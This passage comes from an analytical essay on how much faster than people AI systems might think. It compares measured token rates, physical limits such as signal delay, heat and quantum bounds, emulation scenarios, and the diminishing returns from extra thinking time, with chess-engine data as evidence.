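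At least part of the gain soon proved possible without special chips. On 1 October 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced a version of a still stronger model that runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at up to eight times the standard speed. Later that month, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that two companies were aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second, a speed nobody has yet measured.

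These are the makers' own figures, and "up to" means they are maximums. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has independently measured the standard version of GPT-6 Astra. During the autumn of 2026 it recorded 54 tokens a second for the model at its highest effort setting, 71 in another reading, and 45 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The rate for the same model can change by half within weeks, so a second significant figure in any speed ratio is mostly meaningless.

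| System | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical large model, January 2024 | 50 | Erdil's estimate |
| Codex-Spark, February 2026 | over 1,000 | OpenAI; a smaller model |
| Taalas HC1, February 2026 | 17,000 | Taalas; a small model from 2024 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard, August 2026 | about 54 | implied by OpenAI's figures |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast, August 2026 | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard, autumn 2026 | 45 to 71 | measured by Artificial Analysis |
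| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast, October 2026 | roughly 360 to 570 | eight times the measured range |

Nearly three years later, Erdil's estimate is still about right for the ordinary speed of a leading model, which is around 50 tokens a second. Chips have improved, but companies have used much of the improvement to run larger models. But his figure is too low as a limit, by a factor of at least ten, because a customer with access to Ultrafast can now use a leading model at several hundred tokens a second.

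The slow versions persist in large part because they cost less. OpenAI still regards ordinary AI chips as the cheapest way to produce tokens for most uses. Alderson, a software developer who has written about choosing models for their speed, finds the prices of the fast versions "eye watering". He found that providers of GLM 5.2, a freely available model, ran it at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens a second. He thinks that chips with faster memory could help very good models run at over 500 tokens a second for a reasonable price in 2027.

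### Turning tokens into a speed ratio

To see what these rates mean for k, we can convert them to words at three quarters of a word per token. A model that writes 70 tokens a second, near the top of the range measured for GPT-6 Astra, writes about 52 words a second. One that writes 1,000 tokens a second, as Codex-Spark does, writes about 750 words a second.

Compared with a person talking at 150 words a minute, the first model has a k of about 21 and the second a k of 300. Compared with typing, k is higher because people type more slowly than they talk. One of Erdil's commenters estimates that a quick typist writes one word a second, which gives a k of about 52 for the first model and 750 for the second.

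Comparing whole tasks takes more information. Suppose a skilled programmer needs two hours to find and fix a fault in a program. The model writes 21,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the user never sees, and spends five minutes waiting for tests and other tools. The fix fails, so it goes through all of this a second time and succeeds. (These numbers are invented, but none of them is unusual.)

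At 70 tokens a second, each attempt takes five minutes of writing and five of waiting, so the job takes 20 minutes and k is 6. At 1,000 tokens a second, the writing takes 21 seconds per attempt but the waiting still takes five minutes, so the job takes nearly 11 minutes and k is about 11.

| Comparison | k at 70 tokens per second | k at 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at 150 words a minute | 21 | 300 |
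| Typing at 60 words a minute | 52 | 750 |
| The two-hour repair | 6 | 11 |

The second model writes fourteen times as fast as the first but finishes the repair less than twice as fast. One takeoff forecast assumes that AI researchers will work at fifty times human speed. Models can easily type that fast, even at 70 tokens a second, but both fall well short of it on the repair.

Each of the three comparisons has flaws. Speech and typing rates measure how fast a person produces words, which can take little thought, as when a typist copies a letter. An author who types 60 words a minute may still need a day to write a good page, so ratios based on these rates can be too low for difficult writing. They can also be too high, because they count every token the machine produces, including those in long, wasteful chains of reasoning. Comparing the time to finish a task avoids both problems, but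 that time also depends on the speed of test programs and networks. This comparison also requires a task that both the person and the machine can finish, because k is undefined otherwise.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, which gives another way to compare people with machines. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A very fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The blog post *Ultra Instinct*, by a team lead at the robot maker 1X, gives a figure of a billion bits a second for what the senses take in. At that rate, nearly everything that reaches the eyes and ears has no effect on what a person does.

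According to the same post, 10 bits a second is equivalent to one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. This gives the two models in the example ratios of 70 and 1,000. With four bits to a token, which is closer to the typist's one bit per letter, the ratios are 28 and 400. These are near the figures for typing and speech, as expected, because all of them measure how fast words or choices come out.

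The figure helps to explain what happened to the factor of ten million. Erdil showed that a chip needs millions of ticks to produce a token, and one of his commenters replied that a neuron's firing is also far quicker than any useful piece of thinking. If a person manages one token's worth of choices a second, each choice takes as long as 200 firings of a very fast neuron. A chip with a two-billion-tick clock that writes 70 tokens a second uses about 29 million ticks for each. Per token, the chip therefore needs some 140,000 times as many steps as the neuron, and ten million divided by 140,000 is about 70. (The brain does so much in so few steps because billions of neurons work at the same time.)

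Language models can be slower to respond than people. *Ultra Instinct* puts the delay before a typical chatbot's first token at about half a second, and describes natural human conversation as several times quicker. With that delay, talking to a voice assistant feels like talking over a bad phone line. Once the model starts to answer, it can produce words much faster than anyone can listen to them.

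### Why faster tokens do not mean equally faster results

OpenAI estimates how long its programming models take by adding up the time spent writing the output, reading the input, running tools, and waiting on the network. Faster chips mostly shorten the first two. When the company made Codex-Spark, it found that the other two were limiting the model's speed, and it cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80 percent.

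Alderson gives a rough example of a single step by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by using tools. At 50 tokens a second, the step takes 65 seconds, of which 40 are spent writing, 15 running tools and 10 waiting for a person to review the result. At 250 tokens a second, the writing takes 8 seconds and the rest is unchanged, so a model that writes five times faster finishes the step only about twice as fast, in 33 seconds.

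Cerebras found the same effect in its tests. Er reports that the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished GDPval, a set of tasks from professional office work, 5.6 times sooner than the standard version, with no loss of quality. If the tokens really came 14 times faster, then the standard version spent only about an eighth of its time on anything besides reading and writing tokens. In the Ultrafast run, that share rose to almost two thirds. Even this speedup is far below 14, although Cerebras sells the hardware and has every reason to publish a flattering number.

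The amount of reasoning matters as much as the rate. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how long it works on a problem. According to Artificial Analysis, the model generates tokens at almost the same rate at every setting, but its results differ greatly.

| Effort setting | Tokens per second | Wait for the first word of an answer | Writing time per test task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
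| Low | 49 | 3 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 6 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 52 |
| High | 48 | 37 seconds | 8.0 minutes | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 97 seconds | 9.4 minutes | 55 |
| Maximum | 45 | 200 seconds | 19.2 minutes | 57 |

At maximum effort, the model takes six times as long as at low effort, though its token rate is only slightly lower. It spends most of the 200 seconds before its first visible word on reasoning that the user does not read. Over 19.2 minutes at 45 tokens a second, it writes about 52,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Erdil's tradeoff between quality and speed remains, but users can now make it by changing the effort setting as well as by choosing a smaller model.

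A system can finish tasks sooner without writing faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If a new model writes at the same speed but needs half the tokens for a job, the writing takes half the time, and measurements of tokens per second won't show the improvement. The reverse also happens when a company releases a model that writes quickly but uses far more tokens than it needs to reach an answer. Retries matter too, since a slower model that gets a job right the first time can finish before a fast one that needs three attempts.

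### How long agents take

The most useful evidence on the speed-of-thought assumption would be records of how long machines and people take to do the same long jobs. Plenty of records exist for machines. OpenAI ran simulations of computer use on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI model works with ordinary desktop software. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded at 72.6 percent of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded at 65.7 percent. These times seem far too long for a mind that works ten million times faster than people. A practised office worker might even be faster on some of the tasks, but OpenAI gives no human times for comparison.

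Er reports a test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes with comparable accuracy. If each model took the questions one at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about 16 seconds on each and Claude Fable 5 spent just under two minutes. A specialist could easily spend an hour on one such question, which would put k for the faster model at over 200. But the exam covers so many fields that no single person could answer most of it, however long they had. It also suits a fast model unusually well, because its questions are self-contained, so the model spends little time waiting for anything else.

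For longer jobs, the most quoted figures are the task horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but these do not measure how long the machine took. Calendar times exist for single projects. A report in July 2026 described an 11-day port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. A single model working without a break at 70 tokens a second would write about 67 million tokens in that time, or 6.7 million lines of code at ten tokens a line. That is almost certainly far more than the finished program contains. Much of the time in a project like this probably goes on reasoning, testing and correcting, and several agents may share the work.

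Calculating a speed ratio for the port also requires an estimate of how long people would have taken. If a team of programmers needed a year, k would be about 33 for the project as a whole, and if they needed three months, it would be about 8. Software teams often misjudge schedules by a factor of two or more, so both numbers are rough estimates. They are still far closer to the ratios for a two-hour repair than to a figure based on neurons and transistors.

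## Physical limits on the speed of large minds

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. For a mind with k = 1,000,000, that is about 18 and a half hours of subjective time. If half of such a mind ran in Spain and the other half in New Zealand, each half would wait about a day and a half of subjective time for the other to answer a question, so they would function more like two separate minds than one. Over a real cable the wait would be longer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre.

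### The largest size for a given speed

To measure how much signal delay affects a system, Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, divides the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time one basic processing step takes. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses 10 centimetres of brain in a millisecond, and a neuron's basic step also takes about a millisecond, so the brain's ratio is about one. Nerve signals are far slower than light, but the ratio stays this low because the brain is small.

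A mind that thinks k times faster has steps k times shorter. To keep the brain's ratio, its signals must cross it in 1/k milliseconds, and they cannot travel faster than light. This gives

largest size = speed of light × 1 millisecond ÷ k = 300 kilometres ÷ k

At k = 1,000,000 the mind has to fit within 30 centimetres.

This standard is strict because it requires the whole mind to keep up with single neurons. Sandberg also points out that a human mind acts as a whole only over some hundreds of milliseconds, so a mind running at human speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres, a hundred times the strict limit, before delays slowed it down. His later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* counts a neuron's step as 10 milliseconds and puts the brain's ratio between 0.1 and 10, which gives the same range of sizes.

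| k | Largest size, strict limit | Largest size, loose limit | Subjective time for light to go half way round the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 km | 30,000 km | 0.07 seconds |
| 100 | 3 km | 300 km | 7 seconds |
| 10,000 | 30 m | 3 km | 11 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 30 cm | 30 m | 18.5 hours |

The column that applies depends on how often the parts of a mind must exchange results. In a language model they must do so constantly, and a rough calculation gives a figure close to the strict limit. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 3.3 tokens a second, so a model a million times faster would write a token every 300 nanoseconds. If each token takes 200 multiplications in sequence, as in Erdil's estimate, each multiplication must finish in 1.5 nanoseconds, in which time light travels 45 centimetres. All the hardware that shares a multiplication would have to fit within that distance.

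### Planet-sized computers

Some writers have imagined computers as large as planets, known as Jupiter brains. Sandberg sketches one called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its circuits switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second, so a unit with the brain's ratio of signal delay to switching time can be only 0.3 millimetres across. The processing units form a layer about 1,350 metres thick, and the connections between them fill the interior.

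Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre of Zeus to its surface, long enough for each circuit to switch 30 billion times. Zeus could therefore house an enormous number of very fast minds. As a single mind, though, it would think at roughly human speed, because its diameter of 18,000 kilometres allows a k of only about 1.7, even under the loose limit.

Sandberg's second design, a swarm of computers that surrounds the Sun at the Earth's distance, is far slower. Signals between distant units take 660 seconds, or 11 minutes, on average. If the swarm had to act as a whole, it would need that long to do something that takes a person a tenth of a second.

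Parts of a large mind can work faster than the whole, as they do in people. Low-level systems in the brain handle much of perception and movement by themselves, often several hundred milliseconds before a person becomes conscious of the result. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have many more such levels, with slow ones at the top supervising faster ones below. His later post applies the idea to a civilisation of fast minds. To the civilisation as a whole, the universe might seem to move at a convenient speed, even though it seems frozen to the members.

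A mind this large has no single speed ratio, because an answer that draws on the whole mind takes longer than one that a small region can produce alone. The more decisions its parts can make independently, the less its size slows it down. Bostrom's collective superintelligence has the same problem.

### Heat

Making a fast mind smaller shortens its delays but packs its heat into less space. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2 in heat, which is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Ordinary chips lose information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so the inputs can't be recovered from an output of 0. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), a processor may discard up to one bit per gate per clock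 cycle.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) collects the figures for standard silicon chips. Switching one gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, which is about 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum. Moving a bit across the chip takes about 200 million times the minimum, and fetching one from separate memory takes about eight times as much as that. Moving data therefore accounts for a large part of the energy chips use, and it also causes delay.

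Even at Landauer's minimum, a dense and fast enough machine would produce too much heat. Sandberg considers a molecular computer that holds a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre and switches them all 10^15 times a second. At that minimum, it would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

Landauer's minimum applies only when information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle avoid this by carrying out any calculation reversibly, so that the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. Reversible computers would still have to erase bits to correct errors. They would also give off some heat in normal running, and more at higher speeds, as Hannah Earley calculated in work described by Quanta Magazine (2025). According to the lecture slides *Reversible Logic Devices*, heat per operation usually rises in proportion to speed. Since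 a faster machine also performs more operations per second, its heat per second rises with the square of its speed.

For anyone who mainly wants throughput, this favours large, slow machines over small, fast ones. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* analyses a sphere of quantum-dot circuits that cools only by radiating from its surface. At full speed, the sphere overheats if its radius exceeds 470 metres. At 3 percent of full speed, it gives off a thousandth as much heat per cubic metre, so its radius can reach 470 kilometres. The larger sphere does about 30 million times as many operations a second in total, but each train of thought inside it runs at 3 percent of the speed.

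### The quantum limit

Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a physical system can perform per second. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated that an imaginary one-kilogram laptop using all the energy of its mass could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. That total can be divided among a few fast gates or many slow ones, but adding gates doesn't raise it, because each gate then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

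Nobody is likely to build this laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's total output. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, would perform 10^40 operations a second if each nucleus stored a bit that could change 10^15 times a second.

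The H100, the AI chip in Erdil's comparison with the brain, performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Each operation may take thousands of simple logical steps, but that makes little difference to a gap of 25 orders of magnitude. If Erdil is right that the brain also performs about 10^15 operations a second, a mind with k = 1,000,000 would need about 10^21. That is still far below the quantum limit, so any obstacle to building such a mind will be a more ordinary one.

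### What speed costs an emulation

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes in detail a possible society of brain emulations, or "ems". He thinks doubling an em's speed would roughly double its cost, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, because the brain does so much in parallel. If one processor can simulate a thousand neurons in turn, a thousand processors could simulate them all at once, a thousand times faster and at a thousand times the cost. A subjective year would therefore cost about the same across that range.

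Adding processors stops increasing speed once every part of the brain that can have its own processor has one. Beyond that point, more speed requires faster circuits, and the cost rises more steeply than the speed. Hanson calls the speed at that point the "top cheap" speed, and he estimates it in two ways in the chapter *Scales*.

His first estimate of the maximum speed-up for an em the size of a human brain assumes that signal delay is the limit. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light. Electronic signals are therefore between one million and 300 million times faster, which is also the range for the em's maximum speed-up.

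The second estimate compares the processing speeds of neurons and circuits. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, whereas the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute one firing of a neuron in 10,000 of these switching times, the em would run about a million times faster than a brain. The figure of 10,000 is Hanson's example, and nobody has written the program. The switching time is also for a single very fast circuit. An ordinary chip running at two billion ticks per second takes five microseconds for 10,000 ticks, which lowers the speedup k to 4,000. Hanson adds that expensive energy and cooling could lower the top cheap speed.

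Electricity alone makes a millionfold speed-up expensive today. If thinking at human speed takes one 700-watt H100, thinking a million times faster (k = 1,000,000) takes 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. A program more efficient than the brain's might need much less.

### Small bodies and close neighbours

A fast em would want a small robot body. Limbs swing and spring back at a natural pace, and human reaction times suit human-sized limbs. An object scaled down a thousandfold in the same material vibrates about a thousand times faster. Hanson concludes that an em with k = 1,000 would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control, though gravity would seem weaker to it and the wind stronger. By the same rule, an em with k = 1,000,000 would want a body about the size of a bacterium. It could still operate a human-sized robot, but it would spend nearly all its time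 waiting for its limbs to move.

Fast ems also need to be near one another to talk easily. Hanson calculates that ems with k = 1,000 can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. At that distance a signal takes 50 microseconds each way, so the round trip takes a tenth of a subjective second. At k = 1,000,000 they would have to be within 15 metres.

In an article that Hanson quotes and criticises in *Henson On Ems*, the engineer Keith Henson accepts a longer round-trip delay of two subjective seconds, as on a poor telephone line. Ems a million times faster than people can then be up to 300 metres apart. He imagines them living in spheres 300 metres wide, sunk in the ocean for cooling. Each em occupies a cube 10 centimetres wide, and a single layer of cubes covering the sphere holds about 28 million of them. Each em uses 20 kilowatts and is cooled by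 a litre of water a second, which warms by about 5°C.

The cooling arithmetic is correct, but 20 kilowatts is only a thousand times the power a brain uses, and the mind would run a million times faster. Henson therefore assumes hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain. By Erdil's figures, H100s are 35 times less efficient than the brain.

Henson thinks ems would run this fast because quick thinking is attractive to potential partners, and that each sphere would become a separate culture because of the delays between them. Hanson doubts both claims. Ems reproduce by copying, and competition would favour those that did not pay heavily to look clever, since running a million times faster should cost a million times more. Delay has also not determined the size of cultures in the past. People kept up shared cultures when letters took weeks, and they still have many cultures now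 that they can telephone anyone. Hanson's argument is persuasive for a society, whose members can work alone between messages, but a mind whose parts constantly need each other's results cannot work that way.

### Fast minds and slow computers

Jacob Cannell pointed out another difficulty in the early 2010s. He imagined an artificial cortex made of memristors, electronic components that behave somewhat like the connections between neurons. Each connection would have its own component, so all of them could work at once, and the mind would run a million times faster than a person. Cannell thought it might use a megawatt and cost millions of dollars.

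Such a mind lives through a subjective year about every 30 seconds, but its computers are no faster than anyone else's. A workstation that runs at a billion cycles a second seems to run at only a thousand. Compiling a simple program, or translating it into a form the computer can run, takes a subjective year. No graphics chip can draw the 60 million pictures a second that the mind would need for smooth vision, so it works without vision, through a text terminal. Cannell concluded that it would get little done in engineering or protein folding and would do better to read, write and persuade people, because text takes so little computing power.

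Readers raised several objections. One was that a factory able to make such a massively parallel brain could also make massively parallel computers, and that graphics and most scientific problems can be split into parts that run in parallel. Another reader suggested giving the mind many workstations, so that it could write a large program by itself, without the meetings that slow down a team of programmers. Others doubted that a memristor does everything a real synapse does, or thought Cannell had skipped the hardest step, turning many fast components into a working mind.

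The objection about parallel computers is right about graphics, so Cannell's list of impossible tasks is too long. But the objection does not apply to a program whose steps must run one after another. Brains could be made much faster because their parts are slow and work in parallel. Ordinary processors already run long sequences of steps about as fast as electronics allows, so a fast mind cannot get one that is a million times faster. While it waits for a program to finish, it can do other work that does not depend on the result, as a programmer does during a long compilation.

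In the discussion, Cannell proposed that the mind change speed to suit what it was doing. At human speed, it could live in a detailed simulated world. At a thousand times human speed, it would be limited to the graphics of a simple video game, and at a million times, to text. He and his critics also disagreed about whether a humanlike mind could bear so much isolation.

### The limits at three speeds

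The table compares three demands on a fast mind, using Erdil's figures for chips and for the number of steps in a token.

| Demand | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on H100 chips, for a mind as demanding as a brain | 70 kW | 7 MW | 700 MW |
| Time for each of 200 multiplications per token | 15 microseconds | 150 nanoseconds | 1.5 nanoseconds |
| Subjective wait for a program that runs for 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 3.5 days | 11 months |

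At k = 100, no physical limit is a serious obstacle. The mind can fill a data centre three kilometres wide, and the quickest multiplication on an A100 takes 4.5 microseconds, well within the time available. The fastest leading models of 2026 already write more than 100 times as fast as people speak. Waiting for slow programs is a nuisance, as it is for today's AI agents.

At k = 10,000, the main limits are the time a chip takes to finish each step and the time the mind spends waiting for other computers. An A100's quickest multiplication is 30 times too slow, so the mind needs special hardware. Taalas's chip comes within a factor of two of the necessary token rate, but with a small model. For a large model, the hardware for each step would have to fit within about 30 metres, or a few rows of machines in a data centre. Seven megawatts spread over that space is easy to cool.

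At k = 1,000,000, all of these limits bind at once. Each multiplication, which now takes 6,300 ticks of the A100's clock, would have to finish in about two. Under the strict size limit, chips drawing 700 megawatts would have to fit into a cube 30 centimetres wide. They would give off 26,000 watts per cubic centimetre, while *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* takes 100 as a high figure for current processors. Under the loose limit, the cube can be 30 metres wide, and its heat per cubic metre is only about twice that of a brain.

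Better chips could solve the heat problem. If each operation erases a thousand bits, Landauer's minimum power for this mind is about three kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. But a mind sped up a millionfold that has to work as a unit would still have to be no bigger than a large building, and possibly small enough to fit in a box.

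## What extra thinking time is worth

A mind with k = 1,000 could spend 2.7 subjective years on a decision due tomorrow. How much this would improve the decision depends on the mind, what it already knows and the kind of problem. The returns premise is that results grow in proportion to thinking. There are reasons to doubt this even for work that needs nothing from the outside world.

### The fast-thinking dog

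Vinge doubted that a sped-up dog would ever reach a human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) used that doubt to argue against people who expect the speed of silicon to produce runaway machine intelligence. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. A dog with k = 1,000 would not know that chess has rules, even if its opponent took nine hours over a move and so gave it a subjective year to consider its reply.

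Walsh thought speed was of some use. Faster computers had let AI systems learn from more data, and he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he saw no clear reason to think a higher clock speed could replace them. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, had already observed that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster.

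*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions two replies. One is that an AI might be a brain emulation, so the sped-up mind would be a person's. A person already understands chess, or can learn it, and so can put extra time to use. This reply seems right, but it only rules out the worst case and doesn't settle how much a thousand years of thought would be worth to a person.

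The other reply, which they credit to Kaj Sotala, is that an AI might develop better mental representations than people have, and so quickly surpass them in the quality of its thinking. A representation is a way of holding a problem in mind. A chess master, for example, sees one familiar defensive position where a beginner sees eight separate pieces. Switching from Roman to Arabic numerals let people do long multiplication on paper. If long thinking produces improvements like these, a fast mind could use its speed to learn to think better.

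The value of extra thinking time depends on whether the mind can build the representation it needs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines an immortal, endlessly patient person who cannot learn linear algebra. With enough paper, this person could work through every step of a program that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann. The pages would contain correct linear algebra, but the person would still not understand it.

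Humans have invented new notations and concepts many times, and dogs apparently never have. It is harder to say whether language models can. Current models keep their weights fixed after training, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. A model therefore has to record whatever it works out during a long task in text that it can reread. Human mathematicians also rely heavily on notes, but their brains change as they work.

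### Speeding up the thinker or the world

Walsh's point about experience suggests that any fast mind would think faster without receiving information from outside any faster. Hutter examines this difficulty by letting the speeds of the thinker and its environment vary separately.

A doctor who receives one set of blood results a day from a patient would have 2.7 subjective years to think about each set if she thought 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000). She could consider rare diseases and work through how each treatment might go wrong, so her decisions would be better reasoned. But she would learn very little about the patient per year of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, though he is less confident about this than about the opposite case.

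If the laboratory instead sends results every hour, the doctor's decisions become better informed, although she has less time to think about each result. The limit is now how much information she can take in. In Hutter's example, a worker with very slow colleagues would get more done if they sped up, and to the worker this would feel the same as being slowed down.

If the doctor, the patient and the laboratory all speed up together, nothing changes for any of them. Hutter applies this to a simulated society running on ever faster computers. Its members could notice the speedup only by looking at the real world, which would seem to slow down.

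Each calendar day, the fast doctor gets the same test results as before and has a thousand times as long to think about them, so she loses nothing by the calendar. Her decisions are "less informed" only in the sense that she gets less new information per hour of her own thought. But her patients' outcomes might not improve a thousandfold, because after the first subjective month she may have nothing left to work out until the next blood test.

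Extra time also helps only if the method can use it. Hutter points out that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Some would eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined search and planning problems, but on more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they tend to stop improving before they reach it. In noughts and crosses, the best strategy is so easy to find that more thought is worthless. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take far more computing power than anyone could build.

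### Work that has to happen in order

Yudkowsky makes a case for speed in a section called "Returns on Speed". He argues that the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is time, by which he means the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before people had discovered electricity and shared the discovery. He calls the length of such a chain of events "serial causal depth".

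The brain can fit only about a hundred neuron firings in sequence into one second, so its chains of steps are short. Computers can run far longer ones. If people had kept up a single conversation for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, it would contain about 10^12 remarks. A processor from 2013 performs about a hundred times that many steps in a day. Each step is trivial compared with a remark, though, and comparisons between clock ticks and neurons have the same problem.

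Yudkowsky argues that some discoveries can only be made after others, and his evidence comes partly from Intel. The chip maker spent about 17 percent of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, though with some difficulty. It did not, and he infers that it expected little from more people working at once, because its most valuable discoveries depended on others that had yet to be made. If he is right, a fast mind could get through a series of dependent discoveries sooner than a human laboratory could, however much money the laboratory had. The inference is a bit hasty, because Intel may also have been short of good candidates or, as a commenter on his draft suggested, waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

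He then compares fields. Pure mathematics depends almost entirely on how fast mathematicians think. Particle physics has to wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast might gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. To guess where other fields lie, he asks whether their laboratories close at night. Nobody would leave a particle accelerator idle while the staff slept, but most laboratories do close, so he concludes that equipment is not what limits most research. Closing at night does suggest that benches and microscopes are not scarce, but the experiments themselves may still be slow. A cell culture, for example, grows at the same rate whether or not anyone is in the building.

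Mathematics also offers a rough check on the value of thought by itself. If other fields were slowed mainly by waiting for the physical world, mathematics should have advanced well beyond them. Yudkowsky wonders whether anything outside mathematics is as deep as Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem that had stood for more than 350 years, but he doesn't settle the question.

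As a teenager, he argued that computers doing research would double their own speed at ever shorter intervals. By 2013 he thought faster hardware would probably not be a key factor in runaway AI progress and expected better algorithms to matter more, though he still thought very fast minds would arrive at some point. He guessed that the thinking that had changed his views over the sixteen years in between would fit into about twenty days of uninterrupted thought, perhaps much less. If most people's years are like that, a subjective year of well-organised thinking could be worth far more than an ordinary human year.

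### What a doubling buys in chess

Chess is about as well suited as any task could be to thinking without acting. A chess program, or engine, has the full board position and the exact rules, so it can simulate moves without error. Testers can also have an engine play against itself with a different amount of thinking time for each side.

*Time odds matches* reports its results in Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to score 64 percent, with a draw counting as half a win. The table gives the reported gains for two engines, each of which played at least 1,000 games at every setting.

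| Increase in thinking time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | +37 | +55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | +35 | +47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | +15 | +44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | +27 | +34 |
| Total for 16 times as long | +114 | +180 |

Stockfish's gains vary irregularly, probably because results from matches of this length can easily be off by ten points. Komodo's gains shrink steadily, by about 15 percent with each doubling of thinking time. If that continued, increasing thinking time from one second to a thousand would add roughly 300 points, and going from a thousand seconds to a million would add only about 60 more. Four measurements are far too few for a serious forecast, but gains that shrink at a steady rate like this have a limited total, and the first thousandfold increase provides most of it.

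Part of the reason is that each move allows many replies, and each of those allows many more, so each further step of looking ahead takes more computation than the last. In a test reported in *Doubling of time control*, an older engine, Komodo 9.3, searched 28.0 half-moves deep with about 25 seconds a move and 29.9 with about 50. At that rate, thinking a thousand times as long would let it look only 19 half-moves further.

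Walsh argues more generally that the work some problems require grows exponentially with their size, so even an exponential increase in speed achieves little. Suppose a safe has a row of on-off switches and opens for only one combination. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so someone who tries them a thousand times faster can open a safe with only about ten more switches in the same time. Walsh concedes that this is the worst case and that shortcuts are often good enough for practical programs. Genewein and colleagues say that undirected brute-force search fails even in chess, and that most progress has come from searching more cleverly.

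The extra depth also matters less as play improves. A contributor to *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* explains that an engine changes its choice of move less and less often as it thinks for longer, and that an engine already playing almost perfectly has little left to gain. Even within chess, the rate at which returns fall depends on the position and on how well the engine evaluates positions, as Guid and Bratko found when they ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games.

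The gains have probably shrunk as engines have improved. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, two forum members agree that an earlier Komodo gained about 95 points from doubled thinking time in very fast games and 65 at 15 seconds a move. These gains are larger than the later Komodo's at any setting in the table. Blass, who started the discussion about changes of mind, claims the best engines now gain almost nothing, but gives no measurements.

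Users in the discussion of *Doubling of time control* disagreed about what these numbers mean. One guessed that Komodo would stop gaining at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, because every game against itself would end in a draw. Another objected that this would be a flaw in the rating system, since an engine that thinks for an hour surely finds better moves than one that thinks for a second. Both may be right, because the moves could keep improving after the improvement had stopped winning games. But the returns premise concerns results, so better moves that won no more games would do little to support it.

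### Longer reasoning in language models

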